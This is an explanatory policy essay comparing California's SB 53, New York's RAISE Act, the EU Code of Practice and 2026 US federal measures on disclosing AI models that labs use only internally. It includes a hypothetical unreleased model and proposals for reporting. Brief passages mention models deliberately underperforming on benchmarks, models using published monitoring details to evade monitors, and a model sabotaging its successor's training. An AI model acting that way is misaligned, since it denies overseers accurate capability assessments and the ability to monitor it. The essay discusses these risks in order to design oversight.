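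Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after the first violation. The law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

Large developers must also register with New York State and renew at least every two years, under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The office publishes a list of the companies but not of their models. The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day. The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

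In both states, the revenue threshold could exempt a company that does only unreleased research. Safe Superintelligence sells nothing, so it would probably not have to give either state a summary of the risks, even if it trained the most powerful model in the world. It would still have to report critical safety incidents.

Other states are following. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state to pass a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027. New York may soon go further. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal to require independent audits and give regulators more power to examine how companies develop models.

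### The EU's Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out how companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. The Code's safety chapter covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

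Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They must also write a framework for managing the risks and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. For each risk that a signatory divides into levels, it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its existing models have reached, whether or not it plans to sell that model.

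A company only has to submit the much more detailed Model Report when it places a model on the market. The company must explain in the report how it has used the model, including to develop other models, and give the test results with at least five random samples of the model's work from each relevant test. It must also describe in general terms how its more advanced models may differ from the current one, so the AI Office could learn something about an unreleased model from the report on a released one.

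| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on internal use | Summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risk assessments | Framework, with a Model Report only when a model goes on the market |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Timing | Every three months, or on a schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Within five business days of confirming a framework or an update to it |
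| Serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| What the public sees | Framework, reports on released models, and yearly anonymised incident figures from 2027 | The same, with incident figures from 2028, and a list of registered companies | Summaries, where they would help to assess or reduce risks |

### Employees who report risks

Officials have few ways to check what a lab tells them, so they may depend on employees to reveal what it leaves out. SB 53 gives special protection to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent or punish their reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act, but this protection does not cover reports to journalists. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law or that its work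 poses a specific and substantial danger to the public.

Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on any investigation. Directors must see the reports at least quarterly, except any that accuse them. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a reprisal such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

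An engineer who trains models but has no safety role may not qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protection. California's general whistleblower law still protects such an engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53, but the engineer might discover a serious danger that breaks no law. SB 53's protection is unusually broad in that it covers risks from any general-purpose model at a frontier developer, including models below the threshold of 10^26 training operations, which the company does not have to report.

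The RAISE Act has no equivalent section. The EU Code counts protection from retaliation as one sign of a healthy attitude to risk, including protection for anyone who learned of a danger through work for the company and told the authorities. The binding rules are in the EU's whistleblower directive.

### Federal policy in 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is voluntary and concerns models that a company plans to release. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded, explains in *Under the Radar* that a developer can let the government test a powerful new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Government agencies, including the National Security Agency, use a classified set of benchmarks to decide which models qualify. The order mentions models "under development", but it isn't clear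 whether the government would test them at that stage.

Ten days later the government showed that it could also restrict what happens inside a lab. The Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, and the department lifted most of the restrictions by the end of the month. The government can restrict a model by name only if it knows the model exists, and the controls named only those two models, according to a reported leak of the letter. The America First Policy Institute points out that foreign staff could have kept using a stronger successor, and that one had reportedly finished training in late June.

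The White House presented the framework for voluntary testing to leading companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it. By Nolan's account, it covers closed, state-of-the-art models that present national security risks, though one source said the briefing had not clearly defined those terms. Officials asked for models as close to launch as possible. During the review, the lab's own staff would reportedly have only limited access to the model. That would be an unusual check on internal use, but it also gives labs a reason not to volunteer, because they could lose much of the use of their best model for a month.

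Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, objected that rules to protect the public cannot work if only the companies have read them. The government could publish the definitions and the companies' duties without revealing any test questions. Keeping the benchmark itself classified is reasonable, since labs could train models to do badly on a published one.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI) of 29 September added further voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. An auditor with good access might well discover an unreleased model, but none of these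 deadlines is for a report on a particular model.

### Gaps in the rules

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU rules and a proposed federal law all left ways for internal models to escape oversight.

Both state laws require a developer's framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines the phrase. The company has to decide about everything between a week of trials by ten researchers, which presumably isn't extensive use, and daily use by thousands of engineers, which presumably is. This ambiguity may matter less than Kwon and Casper suggest, because the quarterly summaries cover all internal use.

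In the EU, the uncertainty comes partly from research exemptions. The AI Act does not apply to systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research and development, or to testing before a system goes into service. Kwon and Casper argue that a model used to help build commercial models should not qualify, because its purpose is to improve products.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models also normally begin when a company places a model on the market. But other parts of the Act provide that a company can put a system into service for its own use, and that a model inside such a system should count as being on the market. On this reading, most internal agents would be covered, but no court has tested it. It would also seem to require a Model Report, although Kwon and Casper expect that, for internal models, the AI Office will mainly receive the framework.

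A company may also keep changing a model after assessing it. Suppose it assesses a model in January, then trains it further on the company's own code and connects it to more tools. By March the model may be much more capable, although each change was small. Under the state laws, the company sets the criteria for when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. The EU Code is better because it lists new tools and more computing at run time as reasons to update a Model Report, though the company still judges whether a change is material.

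Regulators also have trouble finding out which models to ask about. Outsiders may see no sign of an internal model, whereas a public one leads to complaints, press coverage and independent tests. The proposed federal law would let officials demand a model's code and weights, but they would first need to know that the company had a model worth examining. Officials can use New York's register to find out which companies to ask, but not which models those companies have.

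Kaplan revealed what is probably a bigger gap when he disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN notes that a colleague of his confirmed that the count includes reinforcement learning, so those models are not frontier models under either state law. The laws still cover Anthropic as a company if it has trained even one larger model, but it would not have to summarize the risks of using the smaller ones internally. California's Department of Technology must recommend any necessary changes to the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Its first report should recommend a threshold that accounts for what a model can do.

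### A model that never leaves the lab

Suppose a lab with billions of dollars in revenue trains a model called Heron, using 3 × 10^26 operations. From February to July 2027, 2,000 employees in California and New York use Heron to write code and run experiments. It is better than any public model and causes no serious incidents. In August the lab replaces it, having never released it or mentioned it in public.

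| Instrument | Would anyone outside the lab learn of Heron? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | State officials probably would, in outline, from about two quarterly summaries, but the lab would not have to name Heron or give its test scores. |
| RAISE Act | New York officials would probably learn about as much. The public would see only that the lab had registered. |
| EU Code | The AI Office might see a forecast of such a model in the lab's framework. It would get a full report only if Heron's internal use counted as placing it on the market. |
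| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Nobody would, unless the lab volunteered, because it never planned a release. |
| White House Accord | The lab's outside auditor might, depending on its access. |

The public would probably learn nothing under any of these laws. Officials might not find out either if the example were slightly different. If training had taken 8 × 10^25 operations, the lab would owe neither state a summary about Heron, though the EU would still presume a systemic risk. The lab would also owe the states no summaries if it had earned less than $500 million the year before. In both cases, a safety employee in California could lawfully warn the attorney general about a serious danger, and that might be the only way anyone outside the lab would hear of it.

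If Heron had caused a critical safety incident, both states would have received a report within days. The public would eventually have seen it only as part of an anonymised total.

### Proposals for better reports

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions for labs to answer. The questions would also cover public models that a lab uses for sensitive internal work, such as writing training code or producing training data. This is sensible because a model can damage the training of its successor whether or not customers can also use it.

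| Category | Examples of what a lab would report |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to public ones, its scores on tests of AI research, and its share of the computing that the lab uses to run models internally |
| Usage | Its tasks, how long it works without human direction, and how much of its work on training systems an expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | How the lab monitors it, and whether staff have tried to make it fool the monitors |
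| Governance | Which uses the lab forbids, roughly how many employees have access, and what happens after worrying behaviour |

With this list, officials would learn far more about Heron than the state laws now require. The answer about expert review would be especially useful, because whether a lab uses a model safely may depend on whether people check its important work as well as on how capable it is.

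*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a single report format that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. It recommends that a lab write a risk report whenever it begins using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and that the report argue that this use is safe. For Heron, the lab would have to write the report in February instead of waiting for the end of the quarter. The lab would share indicators of the threat from insiders mainly with regulators, in confidence.

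The America First Policy Institute is more concerned with giving the federal government early access, and sets out three options:

- Agencies could interpret the executive order's voluntary framework to include undisclosed models.
- The president could require top companies to submit powerful models for testing as soon as they match or exceed the best model otherwise available inside the company.
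- Companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on the capabilities of their best undisclosed models, the computing they use to run them and any weaknesses in their security.

Under all three options, the trigger would be a model's score on the classified benchmarks, whatever its stage of development. Unlike with the 10^26 threshold, a lab couldn't avoid the trigger by training an equally capable model more efficiently. But the current benchmarks concern cyberattacks, so they could miss a model that was unusually good at AI research. A lab that improves its best model every week might also have to submit a new version every week, unless the rules set a minimum improvement.

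Compulsory access would give officials the best evidence, because they could test Heron themselves. It would also bring the government closest to controlling research, and would require many more skilled testers than the government probably has. Regular reporting is easier to start with. A workable law could combine the America First Policy Institute's capability trigger, Maheshwari and colleagues' timing and Charnock and colleagues' questions, and have the government test models whose reports raise concern.

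### The case against disclosure

Labs have good reasons to resist such reports. A competitor could learn from them that a large training run had succeeded, or which research tasks a lab had automated. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that news of a lab moving much more computing to internal use could push its rivals to speed up too, which would defeat part of the reports' purpose. A thief could use the reports to find out which model was strongest and who had access to it. Details of the monitoring could help an intruder, or even the model itself, avoid it.

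Anthropic cited competition to justify its redactions to METR's study of Anthropic's research pace. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Reporting also takes up staff time. Complex tests of AI agents are hard to run well, and running them may take people away from fixing safety problems. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The expense is minor for the largest labs. Ten full-time specialists at $1 million each would cost about 0.05% of Anthropic's annual R&D spending, estimated from the first half of 2026.

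Keeping reports confidential addresses much of the objection about rivals. Charnock and colleagues would give the public short summaries and send sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside experts. SB 53 already restricts the internal-use summaries to officials who need them. Confidentiality does less to prevent theft, because an office that holds reports from every lab is an attractive target for spies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange the reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That could help states that lack their own expertise, but each additional recipient is another place a report could leak from.

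Secrecy also makes it harder to catch a misleading report. Kwon and Casper point out that the state laws require only summaries, without the test data behind them, and provide no independent way to verify them. Nuclear regulators have inspectors on site, and American drug regulators see detailed plans and results during trials. AI regulators could keep reports confidential and still demand the underlying data or send in an auditor.

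Labs could also tell the public more without helping their rivals much. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. A law could require each lab to disclose, after a few months' delay, when its staff began using a new model and whether it was better than any model on sale. Anthropic published that date for Mythos Preview after six weeks, and a competitor could do very little with it.
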